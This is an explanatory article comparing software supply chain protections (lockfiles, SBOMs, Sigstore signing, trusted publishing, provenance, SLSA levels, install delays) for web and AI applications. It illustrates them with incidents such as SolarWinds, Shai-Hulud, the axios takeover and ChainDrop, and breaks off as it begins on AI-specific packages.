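# Supply chain security for web applications and for AI applications: how far apart they are, and why

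## What is a software supply chain, and how is it protected for web applications?

An application's software supply chain is everything in it that other people made, together with the people and systems that build and deliver the application. Most teams write only the code specific to their business and download the rest as packages from a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The npm registry holds about 3 million packages. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a paper on how developers lock packages to specific versions, counts every package in a project's dependency graph as part of its supply chain. In a supply chain attack, the attacker alters a component, and the victims install it themselves during ordinary work.

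Makers of web software have developed shared ways to list such components, sign them, trace them to their source and check them on arrival. Applications that use AI models also have a supply chain, including parts that a conventional website lacks, such as model files, training data and the tools that a model can call. The corresponding protections for most of these parts are missing or little used. The size of the gap depends on how well the web protections work, and large attacks on web package registries continued in 2026.

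### A shop and its support assistant

Suppose a shop sells bicycle parts through a website. The owner wrote the pages and the checkout logic in JavaScript and took forty packages from npm for the rest, including a web framework and a small library that formats dates. These forty direct dependencies need packages of their own, so installing them brings in about a thousand more, called transitive dependencies, most of which the owner has never heard of. When the code changes, a build job on GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts on hosted machines, installs everything, runs the tests and packs the result into a container image. This image is a file that holds the application and the system libraries it needs.

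The owner then adds an assistant that answers customers' questions. Its code uses a gateway library from PyPI, which sends chat requests to different models through a single interface. The model is open, so anyone may download its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The owner downloaded a quantized copy from Hugging Face, the largest hub for such files. A volunteer made the copy by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which lets the model fit on the shop's server. An adapter, a small file of extra weights, improves how the model handles bicycle vocabulary. Before each answer, the assistant searches a retrieval index, a store of passages from manuals and help pages. A tool server lets the model look up orders and start refunds.

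| | Website | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Code from a registry | JavaScript packages from npm | Gateway library and the packages it needs, from PyPI |
| Largest outside component | Web framework and JavaScript runtime | Quantized model from Hugging Face |
| Add-on that changes its behaviour | Framework plug-ins | Adapter |
| Content | Product database, which the staff fill | Retrieval index, which a script builds from manuals and help pages |
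| Link to other systems | Client package for the payment service | Tool server for orders and refunds |
| Material behind the components | Source code, mostly public | Training data, often unpublished, and the original weights |
| Build and delivery | Build job and container image | The same, plus the volunteer's conversion of the model |

The protections described below were developed for the items in the website column. Nearly everything in that column that comes from outside is code, and someone can usually read the source it came from.

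### Two incidents that shaped the field

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that attackers had got into the build system of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. When the compiler started, their malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the update with its own key and shipped it, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the update.

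Log4Shell followed a year later. It was a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that writes log messages, and it let an outsider run code on a server by getting a specially formed line of text into the server's logs, for instance through a search box. Nobody had tampered with the library. Many organisations struggled to find out where they were running it, because it often arrived as a transitive dependency inside a product they had bought.

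Between these two events, US Executive Order 14028 of May 12, 2021 gave the Commerce Department 60 days to publish the minimum content of a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) that July. NTIA had been working with industry on component transparency since 2018, so the order sped up an existing effort.

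### Version numbers and lockfiles

The owner's manifest, a file named package.json, lists the forty direct dependencies, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. Version numbers on npm have three parts, and the range ^4.2.0 accepts any later release whose first part is 4. Ranges bring in fixes automatically, but they bring in an attacker's release just as easily. If someone steals a maintainer's account and publishes version 4.2.1 of the date library with a password stealer inside, a fresh installation later that day may include it.

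Engineers use a lockfile to pin each package, which means fixing it to an exact version and file instead of a range of versions. Once npm has worked out which versions fit together, it writes the whole tree into a lockfile called *package-lock.json*, which the owner stores with the source code. For each package, the lockfile records the exact version, the address from which npm fetched it, and an integrity string. The integrity string is a hash, a short value that a fixed calculation (usually SHA-512) derives from the bytes of the file. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-512 value. At the next installation, npm downloads the package, repeats the calculation and stops if the result doesn't match the recorded hash.

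Most package managers now write a lockfile. In *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared seven package managers, for languages including JavaScript, Python, Rust, Go and Java, and found that they vary widely in how they generate the file and what they put in it. In npm, the protection also depends on the command. In *The package-lock.json guide*, Copes explains that plain "npm install" may rewrite the lockfile when the manifest allows or requires a different dependency tree, whereas "npm ci" fails if the manifest and lockfile disagree. A build job that uses "npm ci" therefore either installs the dependencies the owner last approved or stops without installing any.

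With a lockfile, the shop's build does not install Tuesday's bad release, and it rejects a copy of 4.2.0 altered on a mirror or in transit. The lockfile does not help if 4.2.0 was already malicious when npm recorded its hash, and each update brings the same risk. Writing exact versions into the manifest is not enough, because it fixes only forty packages. *Pinning Is Futile* notes that developers usually cannot control whether their dependencies pin or float the packages beneath them, so only the lockfile fixes the other thousand.

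A package with the right hash can still do damage during installation, because npm packages can include scripts that run at that point. For years, npm ran these scripts automatically. GitHub, which owns npm, announced in July 2026 that npm version 12 runs dependencies' install scripts only if the user has explicitly allowed them (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Version 12 also fetches dependencies directly from Git repositories only if the user opts in. Malicious code elsewhere in a package still runs once the application loads it.

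### Vulnerability records and scanners

A pinned package stays at the same version even after researchers find a flaw in it, so the owner needs a way to learn about flaws. The common reference is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system, which the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999 with US government funding. Each record has an identifier (Log4Shell's is CVE-2021-44228), a description and a list of the affected products and versions.

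A dependency scanner reads the lockfile, looks up each package's name and version in a database of published vulnerabilities, and reports any matches with the nearest version that fixes them. The "npm audit" command does this on the owner's machine. GitHub's Dependabot does it continuously and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, for the owner to accept.

Scanning works against attackers who exploit published flaws. Such attackers are common because anyone can read the vulnerability records and many sites are slow to update. Scanning cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported, so it misses a malicious release during the first hours, when the release does most of its harm. Scanners also raise alarms over vulnerable functions that the application never calls. The number of vulnerability records is a poor measure of software quality. NTIA observed that software with more disclosed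 vulnerabilities may be less risky to use, because researchers are evidently examining it.

Updating quickly protects the shop against known flaws but exposes it to new malicious releases. In July 2026, GitHub changed Dependabot to account for both risks. The tool now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing an ordinary version update, which gives others time to notice malware. It still proposes security updates immediately. The delay helps only if someone examines the release during those three days.

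### The software bill of materials

A lockfile covers the packages that one package manager installs in one project. It does not list the system libraries in the container image, and the shop's customers and suppliers never see it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) covers the finished product and is supplied with it to whoever buys or runs the software.

NTIA required an SBOM to include seven pieces of information: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifier, its dependency relationship, the author of the list and when the list was made. The two dominant formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are both machine-readable. Identifiers need care because software has no single naming system. Companies merge and open-source projects split, so the same library can appear under several names. If a scanner can't match a component's name in the SBOM to the name in a vulnerability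 record, it won't report the vulnerability.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces the NTIA text after five years of use. The US cybersecurity agency published it in July with 17 partner bodies from North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. It adds a hash for each component, so that an entry identifies exact bytes and not only a name and version number. It also adds a signature by the list's author and a field for the stage at which the list was generated, because a list drawn from source code before the build can differ from one extracted from the finished program. The new minimum includes all transitive dependencies, and an explicit statement wherever the author does not know something or is withholding it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in the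 technical documentation. CISA and its G7 partners issued separate guidance for AI systems in May 2026.

An SBOM helps operators find vulnerable components quickly, but it doesn't stop attacks by itself. When a flaw like Log4Shell is disclosed, an operator of a thousand programs can search their SBOMs for the affected component. CISA's standard is that a recipient should be able to conclude from a component's absence that the flaw does not affect the product, but this conclusion is reliable only if the list is complete and accurate. An SBOM would have done little against a compromised build like that of SolarWinds, because the malicious code was inside a component that the SBOM would have listed correctly.

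### Signatures without long-lived keys

A hash shows that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but it doesn't show who made the file. To show that, the maker uses a private key to calculate a digital signature over the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved that exact file.

PGP was long the usual tool for signing open-source software. Each developer creates a pair of keys and guards the private one for years. The mathematics is sound, but developers lost keys or let them leak, and users couldn't reliably tell which key belonged to whom. When PyPI reviewed the PGP signatures that maintainers had uploaded, it found many that neither the registry nor its users could verify. It has since removed support for PGP signatures.

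Sigstore, a free public service that opened in 2021, replaces the long-lived key with an identity that the signer already has. It relies on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard with which one service can vouch to another for who somebody is, the same mechanism as a "log in with Google" button. A build job can have such an identity as well as a person. When the maintainer of the date library publishes a release from a build job on GitHub Actions, the signing goes as follows:

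1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement, valid for a short time, that names the repository and the workflow file that is running.
2. The job creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that repository and workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
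4. The job signs the package with the private key and discards the key.
5. Rekor, a public log to which entries can only be added, records the signature and the certificate.
6. Later, a user's software checks the signature against the file, the certificate against Fulcio, and the log entry against both. It then compares the identity in the certificate with the one it expected.

The log entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid, so a ten-minute certificate remains useful for years. The log also publicly records every signature, so a maintainer can discover one made in the project's name without permission.

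The last comparison matters because an attacker can obtain a valid Sigstore signature for a malicious file under the attacker's own identity. Checking that the signature is valid is therefore almost useless unless the user also checks that it came from the date library's own repository. The second check lets the user reject a file that an intruder has replaced on the registry or on a mirror. Neither check helps if the intruder controls that repository, because Sigstore's *Security model* treats a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity. Sigstore also says that the log can be trusted in the long term only if somebody monitors it, and acknowledges that its operator could forge a timestamp more easily over a short period than over a long one.

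Developers adopted the service quickly, with 46 million signatures in the first 13 months, according to Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*. They interviewed 17 security practitioners and found that identity-based signing had eased earlier problems with keys. The work of fitting the tools into existing systems held adoption back, as did privacy concerns and obstacles inside organisations. Because the sample was small and recruited largely through personal contacts, the interviews can show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are.

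### Trusted publishing

Signing protects a package after it is built, but the credential used to upload it to the registry is a separate weak point. Traditionally, a maintainer generated a token, which is a long password for machines, and stored it in the build service's settings. The token stayed valid for months or years, and anyone who copied it could publish as the maintainer.

Trusted publishing uses the same OIDC mechanism to remove the need for a stored token. The maintainer registers once which repository and workflow file may publish the package. Each build job then presents its identity token, and if the token matches the registered details, the registry issues a short-lived upload credential that covers only that project. PyPI introduced the method in 2023, and Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build it, reports in *Attestations* that more than 19,000 projects had registered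 a trusted publisher within 18 months. The method became available for all npm packages in July 2025 (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025).

An attacker who finds an old build log or searches a developer's laptop now finds no usable token, provided that the maintainer has also disallowed conventional tokens. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, the registry accepts them alongside the new method until the maintainer changes a setting. Some conventional tokens bypass two-factor login, which requires additional proof from a phone or security key. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) sets January 2027 as the target for ending direct publication with tokens that do so.

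An attacker who gets inside the build job is harder to stop, because malicious code running in the publishing workflow, perhaps from a compromised build tool, can request an identity token just as the legitimate script does. npm's remedy is staged publishing, in which the job only submits the release and a maintainer must approve it with two-factor login before anyone can install it. The protection this gives depends on how carefully the maintainer checks the contents of the release. For configurations created since September 3, 2026, npm enables staging by default, and maintainers must choose direct publication separately.

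### Provenance attestations and the SLSA levels

Trusted publishing authenticates the publisher to the registry, but it gives the shop's owner no evidence of where the date library came from. A provenance attestation provides that evidence. It is a signed record of the source and build process that produced an artifact, which is any built file that people distribute. The record identifies the file by its hash and lists the repository, the exact commit (the saved state of the code) and the build workflow. Sigstore supplies the signature, so the record doesn't need a long-lived key either.

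GitHub's *npm provenance public beta* (2023) introduced provenance on npm in April 2023, and GitHub's *npm provenance general availability* (2023) opened it to all in September. At first, maintainers had to request it with an extra option on the publishing command. Since 2025, it has been automatic with trusted publishing from GitHub Actions or GitLab, but only when both the package and its source repository are public. When a user views a package on the npm website, the registry checks that the linked commit still exists and shows an error if the repository no longer exists. PyPI added attestations in late 2024 under the PEP 740 specification. It verifies each attestation at upload and rejects any that fail, so it does not accumulate useless signatures as it did with PGP.

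How far to believe such a record depends on who wrote it and how well protected the writer was. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that began at Google and now belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation, grades this. SLSA's *Build* defines the levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | None | None |
| Build 1 | A record of how the build happened, which need not carry a signature | Catches mistakes, such as a release from a commit that is not in the official repository; easy to forge |
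| Build 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Stops alteration of the file after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform also isolates each run and keeps the signing secret away from the project's own build steps | Stops most tampering during the build |

Level 3 is meant to limit what an attacker inside one build job can do. At level 2, such an attacker might reach the signing secret and forge provenance, or leave something behind that alters the next run. One run can influence a later one through a shared cache of downloaded packages, for example, and npm's sample publishing workflow turns caching off in release builds. Ordinary npm provenance corresponds to level 2, according to SLSA's announcement *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (2023), which also offered a separate builder for maintainers who want level 3.

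The SolarWinds attackers altered the code during the build. Level 2 in the table would not have helped, because the company's platform would have signed an accurate-looking record of the corrupted build. Level 3 addresses this kind of tampering, but it assumes that the platform itself is sound, and the SolarWinds attackers had taken over the build machine.

Even at level 3, provenance covers the path from source to package but not the source itself. If an attacker steals a maintainer's GitHub account and commits the password stealer to the official repository, the official workflow will build it and every field of the attestation will be accurate. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns users that provenance does not guarantee the absence of malicious code. Provenance does give them a reliable link to the source, which they can then read. Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a Source track that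 addresses part of this gap, and the track's second level concerns the history and provenance of the code.

With some effort, the owner can detect a change in how a package is published. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* gives the example of a project whose releases begin to come from a different publisher. A thief with a stolen upload token typically publishes from a laptop, which produces no attestation, so a missing attestation is a warning to anyone who checks a package that has always had one.

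### Reproducible builds

All the provenance in the previous examples comes from the build platform, so anyone who relies on it has to trust that platform. Reproducible builds provide a way to check the platform's output. A build is reproducible if an independent party can use the same source, tools and instructions to produce a file that is identical in every byte. If two parties build separately and their files' hashes match, an attacker would have had to corrupt both builds in the same way to tamper with the file undetected.

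Most builds lack this property unless developers work to achieve it. Compilers and packaging tools may write the current time or the path of the build directory into their output, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Volunteers in Debian, a Linux distribution, have spent more than a decade removing such differences from thousands of packages. For the shop's JavaScript, the task is easier when a package contains plain source files than when a tool has compressed and merged them.

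Reproducible builds address the SolarWinds attack more directly than the other protections here. The malicious code was never in the source repository, so a second build on a clean machine would have produced a different file. SLSA also permits a platform to generate level 2 provenance from a reproducible build after the fact. Comparing builds cannot detect malicious code in the source, because both builds will include it. It also fails if both builds use the same corrupted compiler, a possibility that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984.

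### Four tests of maturity

A protection can exist on paper for years before it makes anyone safer. Four questions separate the stages, and they apply to a package, a model file or a dataset alike:

1. Is there an agreed specification, so that different tools mean the same thing by a signature or a list?
2. Do working tools exist that an ordinary developer can use?
3. Are they widely used, or on by default?
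4. Does the party that installs the artifact check the result?

npm's lockfile passes all of them. The format has public documentation, npm writes the file without being asked, and every installation from it compares the hashes, whether or not the owner knows what a hash is. Vulnerability scanning comes close. The records have a common form and the tools are free, but a scanner only reports, and a person has to act on the report.

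Attestations do less well on the last question. On npm the owner checks them with a separate command, "npm audit signatures", that ordinary installation does not require. PyPI had a specification, PEP 740, from the start and verified each upload itself. Maintainers who used trusted publishing with the standard GitHub workflow produced attestations without changing anything, and Sigstore attributed the rapid adoption of attestations to this default. But PEP 740 did not specify any check by the installer, and when attestations came into use in late 2024, neither pip nor uv, the common Python installers, performed one. Trail of Bits, whose engineers had built much of the system, called this an unacceptable end state because an attestation protects only those who verify it. It proposed that installers store the identity that signed each package in a lockfile, next to the hashes, and halt if that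 identity changes.

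## How well do the protections for web software work in practice?

Trusted publishing has spread quickly on PyPI since it began there in April 2023, but most new files are still uploaded without it. Trail of Bits counted about 19,000 projects using it after 18 months, and PyPI (2025) reported more than 50,000 in its review of the year. Over 20% of the files that maintainers uploaded in 2025 came through trusted publishers, and 17% of uploads included an attestation.

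Other registries added trusted publishing later. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), RubyGems (for Ruby) added it in December 2023, npm and crates.io (for Rust) in July 2025, and NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET) in September 2025. GitHub had meant to let adoption on npm grow at its own pace, but after a wave of account takeovers it announced plans to disallow upload tokens by default and limit the remaining ones to seven days.

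There are fewer figures for provenance. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, collected the release histories of packages on five registries between April 2024 and September 2026 and recorded the evidence each release left. The table gives the share of packages with such evidence on at least one release.

| Registry | Evidence of how a release was built | Other evidence |
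|---|---|---|
| npm | Provenance for 43% of packages | The publishing account, and a signature made with the registry's own key |
| PyPI | Attestations for 40% | A publisher's name, but only for uploads with an attestation |
| crates.io | An unsigned record of repository and commit for 13% | The publishing account |
| Maven Central (for Java) | None in the main records | PGP signatures for 99% |
| RubyGems | None in the main records | Sigstore-type signatures for 5.9% of releases, through a separate interface |

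The samples over-represent packages with regular releases, because a package needed at least four releases in the period to qualify. In one sample, half of the popular candidates met this condition, compared with only 13.7% of those drawn at random. Packages whose maintainers stopped publishing before 2023 cannot have npm provenance, so the share across the whole registry must be lower than 43%. Even among regularly released npm packages, 51.4% of popular ones had provenance, compared with 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Many of the bicycle shop's thousand transitive dependencies would therefore have no provenance.

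### Shai-Hulud and the axios takeover

Shai-Hulud was a worm, malware that spreads by itself, which travelled in npm packages. GitHub learned of it on September 14, 2025. Attackers had taken over maintainers' accounts and added install scripts to popular packages; the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces the start of the attack to @ctrl/tinycolor. On each machine that installed an infected package, the script searched for credentials, including npm tokens, GitHub tokens and keys for cloud services. The worm used stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages, which spread it to the users of those packages.

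Security researchers identified the first infected packages, and the total passed 500, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). GitHub removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware, which stopped it from spreading. A second wave followed in November.

The Shai-Hulud worm relied on install scripts that ran automatically and on upload tokens that maintainers had stored on their machines. npm 12 addresses the first weakness and trusted publishing addresses the second, but when the worm appeared, npm 12 was ten months away and trusted publishing had been available on npm for only about six weeks.

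The March 2026 attack on axios succeeded even though the project had already adopted trusted publishing. Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, with about 100 million downloads a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) relays the lead maintainer's account. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what appeared to be its staff. In a video meeting that followed, the maintainer saw a message saying that something on their computer was out of date. They installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker remote control of the computer and access to the npm account.

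The attacker published version 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on March 31 and version 0.30.4, on an older release line, at about 01:00. The only change to the code in 1.14.1 was a new dependency whose install script fetched malware. Outside researchers noticed within about 40 minutes. People reported the compromise on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used the stolen account to delete the reports. A second maintainer, who lacked the permissions to lock the attacker out, contacted npm directly. npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

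Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, found that the axios project had set up trusted publishing for its current 1.x line, but its older line still used a long-lived token. The maintainer's account also had two-factor login. Neither measure stopped an attacker who controlled the maintainer's computer, because npm still accepted releases published directly from the account. A project with a lockfile was safe if its build installed from that file and nobody updated axios during the three-hour attack. Without a lockfile, a project that specified a version range such as ^1.13.0 would install the malicious release. The attacker's mistakes limited the harm, because the Linux malware crashed inside containers, where many build jobs run.

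GitHub announced that, from June 2026, npm makes a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours if its email address changes or someone logs in with a recovery code. This lock would probably have delayed the axios attack, because the attacker changed the account's email address. An attacker could avoid that trigger by leaving the address unchanged.

### Malware from the official workflow

In both attacks, the malicious releases bypassed the projects' normal build workflows, but later attackers also used the workflows themselves. Several more npm campaigns followed in 2026, including Mini Shai-Hulud, which involved 314 packages according to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*. The ChainDrop worm, which appeared in August, began with a trusted publisher.

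The ChainDrop worm first infected keyv, a storage library with 154 million downloads a week. According to the Russian news report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), attackers compromised the project's release process on GitHub Actions, added malicious code to version 6.0.0 and published it through keyv's own trusted publisher. The worm then spread through stolen tokens. That report counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher figure from the security company Aikido. The affected packages include some of the most widely used on npm, and Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, put their combined installations at over two billion a month.

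Provenance gives no warning in such a case, and staged publishing, which might have stopped the release, was optional when ChainDrop appeared. Attacks of this type have been a small share of the total so far. Santos-Grueiro examined 4,229 malicious npm versions from published advisories and found that attackers had released 119 of them, about 3%, through the project's own trusted publisher.

Trusted publishing on npm also had its own flaw. The registry identified a project's GitHub repository by name instead of by the permanent number GitHub assigns it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish the package. Researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed this way and successfully tested the attack on a package of their own, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted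 Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). The resulting release had a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository. Because that repository used the old name, a user who checked it against an earlier attestation could have found that the names matched.

GitHub announced a fix on October 2, 2026. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless someone publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say whether this also applies to configurations that maintainers had used before the change. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

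### A rule against weaker evidence

The axios attacker left a trace in npm's public records. For version 1.14.0, they listed GitHub Actions as the publisher and showed that the release came through the project's trusted publisher. For 1.14.1, they listed the maintainer's personal account, with the attacker's email address. An ordinary installation does not compare the records of the two versions.

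In November 2025, the package manager pnpm, an alternative to npm's own client, added an optional rule that ranks releases by the evidence of their origin. Releases from a trusted publisher rank highest, followed by those with only provenance, then those with no evidence. Under this rule, pnpm refuses to install a version that ranks below the best earlier version of the same package. The rule would have blocked both malicious axios releases. Santos-Grueiro measured how often it also blocks legitimate packages and how many other attacks it could have caught.

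To measure how often the rule blocks legitimate packages, Santos-Grueiro took the 1,000 most-downloaded packages on npm and 997 drawn at random from the 10,000 most recently updated. The test, run on September 27, 2026, used pnpm 10.29.3 to resolve the latest version of each package, with the rule on and other settings at their defaults. pnpm refused 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). In most cases the package itself was acceptable, but the rule blocked one of its dependencies.

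One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. Semver is a small library for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023, its maintainers fixed a vulnerability in the current 7.x line and published the fix with provenance. A month later, a maintainer applied the same fix to the older 6.x line and published it by hand. pnpm orders releases by date, so it finds less evidence for 6.3.1 than for the earlier 7.x release and rejects the security fix as a possible takeover. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had enabled the rule, and 994 of them listed this version as an exception.

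To estimate how many attacks the rule could catch, Santos-Grueiro checked every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026. Of the 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised, 289 (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher on at least one release before the attack. The rule could not help with the rest, because pnpm had no stronger evidence to compare against. The percentage is uncertain because worms hit many packages at once, and two campaigns supplied about half of the 289. Allowing for this gives a range of 6.5% to 43.9%.

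Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 incidents, involving 41 malicious releases, in which attackers had used stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17 releases, all from the five incidents whose packages had earlier evidence. Of the 24 it missed, 13 were published before npm supported provenance. Wider adoption of provenance should therefore make the rule more useful, if attackers do not adapt.

With the access they had in each incident, the attackers could easily have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past pnpm by adding evidence. For 13 of these, provenance from any repository the attacker controlled would have been enough, because the rule checks that provenance exists but not which repository it names. The other two were the axios releases, where the attacker controlled the account and could have replaced the trusted publisher.

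Users have asked pnpm to compare versions only within the same major line, which would let semver 6.3.1 through. That change would also have let through the attacker's axios 0.30.4, because the genuine 0.30.3 came from the same account and had no provenance either. A rule of this kind detects changes in how a project publishes, which maintainers sometimes make for good reasons.

### Waiting a day

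On the reconstructed incidents, a strict one-day delay did better than the evidence rule and is much simpler. The package manager ignores any version less than a day old, which would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. Half of them were online for 3.1 hours or less before the registry removed them. A seven-day delay would have kept out 40, and the removal time of the remaining one is unknown. The evidence rule flags all five releases that the one-day delay would have let through, so it still adds protection to a short delay.

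If everyone waited, there would be fewer victims to notice that something was wrong. But detection now depends less on victims, because registries and security companies examine new releases as they appear. GitHub scans every version on npm, where developers publish over 30,000 packages a day and hundreds of these contain malicious code. A person confirms each detection before the registry acts, since even a 1% rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. In one case, on October 8, 2026, researchers identified a malicious release of the npm package for Tensorlake, a cloud service, about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). PyPI handled 66% of malware reports in 2025 within four hours of receiving them and 92% within a day, but a report may come long after the upload.

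The figure of 36 out of 41 probably overstates how well the delay works, because Santos-Grueiro took the incidents from public write-ups, which over-represent attacks on well-known packages that many people watch. In the larger set of 4,229 malicious versions, 76% had an advisory within one day and 83% within a week. These shares may somewhat understate how quickly the versions were removed, because advisories often come after removal.

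Some malware stays available for years. In October 2026, the security company Checkmarx described MALFEX, a campaign whose operator had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023, with about 40,000 downloads in total (Arghire, 2026, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*). Clubic's *MALFEX* reports that three of the packages were still available when the researchers last checked. Two of those had no entry in the OSV vulnerability database, so a scanner that relied on it would have missed them. A delay works best against a sudden change in a package that many people already depend on, but the attacker created these packages, and they had few users.

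Since version 11, pnpm has by default waited one day before installing a new release, but it installs a newer one if no release in the requested range is old enough. In current versions, a delay that the user sets explicitly is strict. The one-day delay also holds back urgent security fixes, whereas Dependabot exempts security updates from its three-day wait.

### SBOMs and signing inside organisations

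Registry data can't show what companies and public agencies do with an SBOM or a signature once they have it. The Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2), a research group at four American universities, holds private meetings on such questions. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies, and *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of 10 practitioners from eight organisations. The groups were small and the participants were already interested in the subject, so the reports show which difficulties arise but not how common they are.

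The government participants had trouble getting usable SBOMs. Some vendors said they could not produce one, while others supplied a partial list or said only that the product contained open-source software, without naming it. Vendors also argued that agencies could not force them to hand over a full SBOM without a direct government requirement. Different tools still produced different lists for the same program. One participant asked vendors for source code and generated the SBOM from it, because that was the only kind of SBOM the participant could fully trust.

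Agencies that had good lists found them useful. One participant said that an SBOM made it possible to look only at the components that had changed in a new version, without analysing the whole program again. But lists often covered a single component and left out its transitive dependencies, which CISA's 2026 minimum now requires lists to include. Adoption was low for VEX, a companion document in which a product's maker states whether a known flaw in one of its components affects the product. The participants thought that companies avoided such statements partly for fear of legal liability.

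US policy on attestations has also moved back and forth. According to the participants, an executive order of January 2025 required machine-readable attestations from suppliers, and a later order withdrew the requirement. That left a form on which a company's chief executive declares that the company follows secure practices. One participant observed that a company can follow such practices and still produce insecure software.

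The industry group described similar problems with signing and provenance. Many participants were unsure how to interpret the SLSA levels or apply them to their own build systems. Verifying provenance was hard at scale because of the volume of records, the work of replacing keys and the number of systems involved. Few participants could use reproducible builds consistently. Most teams let developers choose dependencies freely and relied on tools such as Dependabot to flag problems after a package was in use.

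### Web software on the four tests

Web software has good specifications and tools, but most of the protections are only partly adopted. Lockfiles, SBOMs, Sigstore signatures and provenance all have public formats and free software, although different SBOM generators still produce different results for the same project. A minority of PyPI uploads come through trusted publishers, and fewer than half of the regularly updated npm packages that Santos-Grueiro sampled have any provenance. Lockfile hashes are more widely used because npm compares them by default.

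Checks by the party that installs a package are the weakest point. Trail of Bits proposed halting when a package's signer changes, but depending on its design, such a check can raise frequent alarms or miss attacks. Santos-Grueiro tested checks of this type on packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases. Comparing the full identity in the certificate raised an alarm for 75.8% of the packages, largely because the certificate names the Git branch or tag, which often changes between releases. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the figure to 13.9%, and a practical check could accept any tag from the same repository and workflow. But none of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstruction had a Sigstore signature, so a check that skips unsigned releases would have caught none of them. To protect against stolen accounts, an installer must also treat a missing signature as a warning, and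 it would then stop at semver 6.3.1, as pnpm does.

The most dependable protections for the owner of the bicycle shop are those that don't require judging a publisher. Installing from a lockfile, leaving install scripts off and waiting a few days before ordinary updates would have kept out both Shai-Hulud and the axios malware. These measures work whether or not a package's maintainer has adopted provenance.

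## Do AI applications get the same protection for their ordinary packages?

Most of the software in an AI application is ordinary code. In the bicycle shop's support assistant, the gateway library, the program that loads the model and the code that searches the manuals all come from package registries. Lockfiles, vulnerability scanners, signatures and provenance work on these packages exactly as they do on a web framework, so any gap in protection comes from how people publish and install the packages.

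The defaults are weaker, however. Developers write most AI code in Python, and unlike npm, Python's standard installer, pip, doesn't write a lockfile during an ordinary installation. The command "pip install litellm" fetches the newest compatible release. To get what npm provides automatically, a team has to list exact versions and hashes itself or use a tool such as uv, which writes a lockfile. Websites written in Python have the same problem.

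### Forty-eight projects, 11,508 packages

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) estimated how much code of this kind an AI system can involve. They divided the work of collecting data, training models and running them into functional roles, such as storing search vectors or scheduling training jobs. With help from a large language model, they listed open-source candidates for each role. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog or a system paper, confirmed that somebody used it in production. The final reference stack has 48 projects, with at least one for every role.

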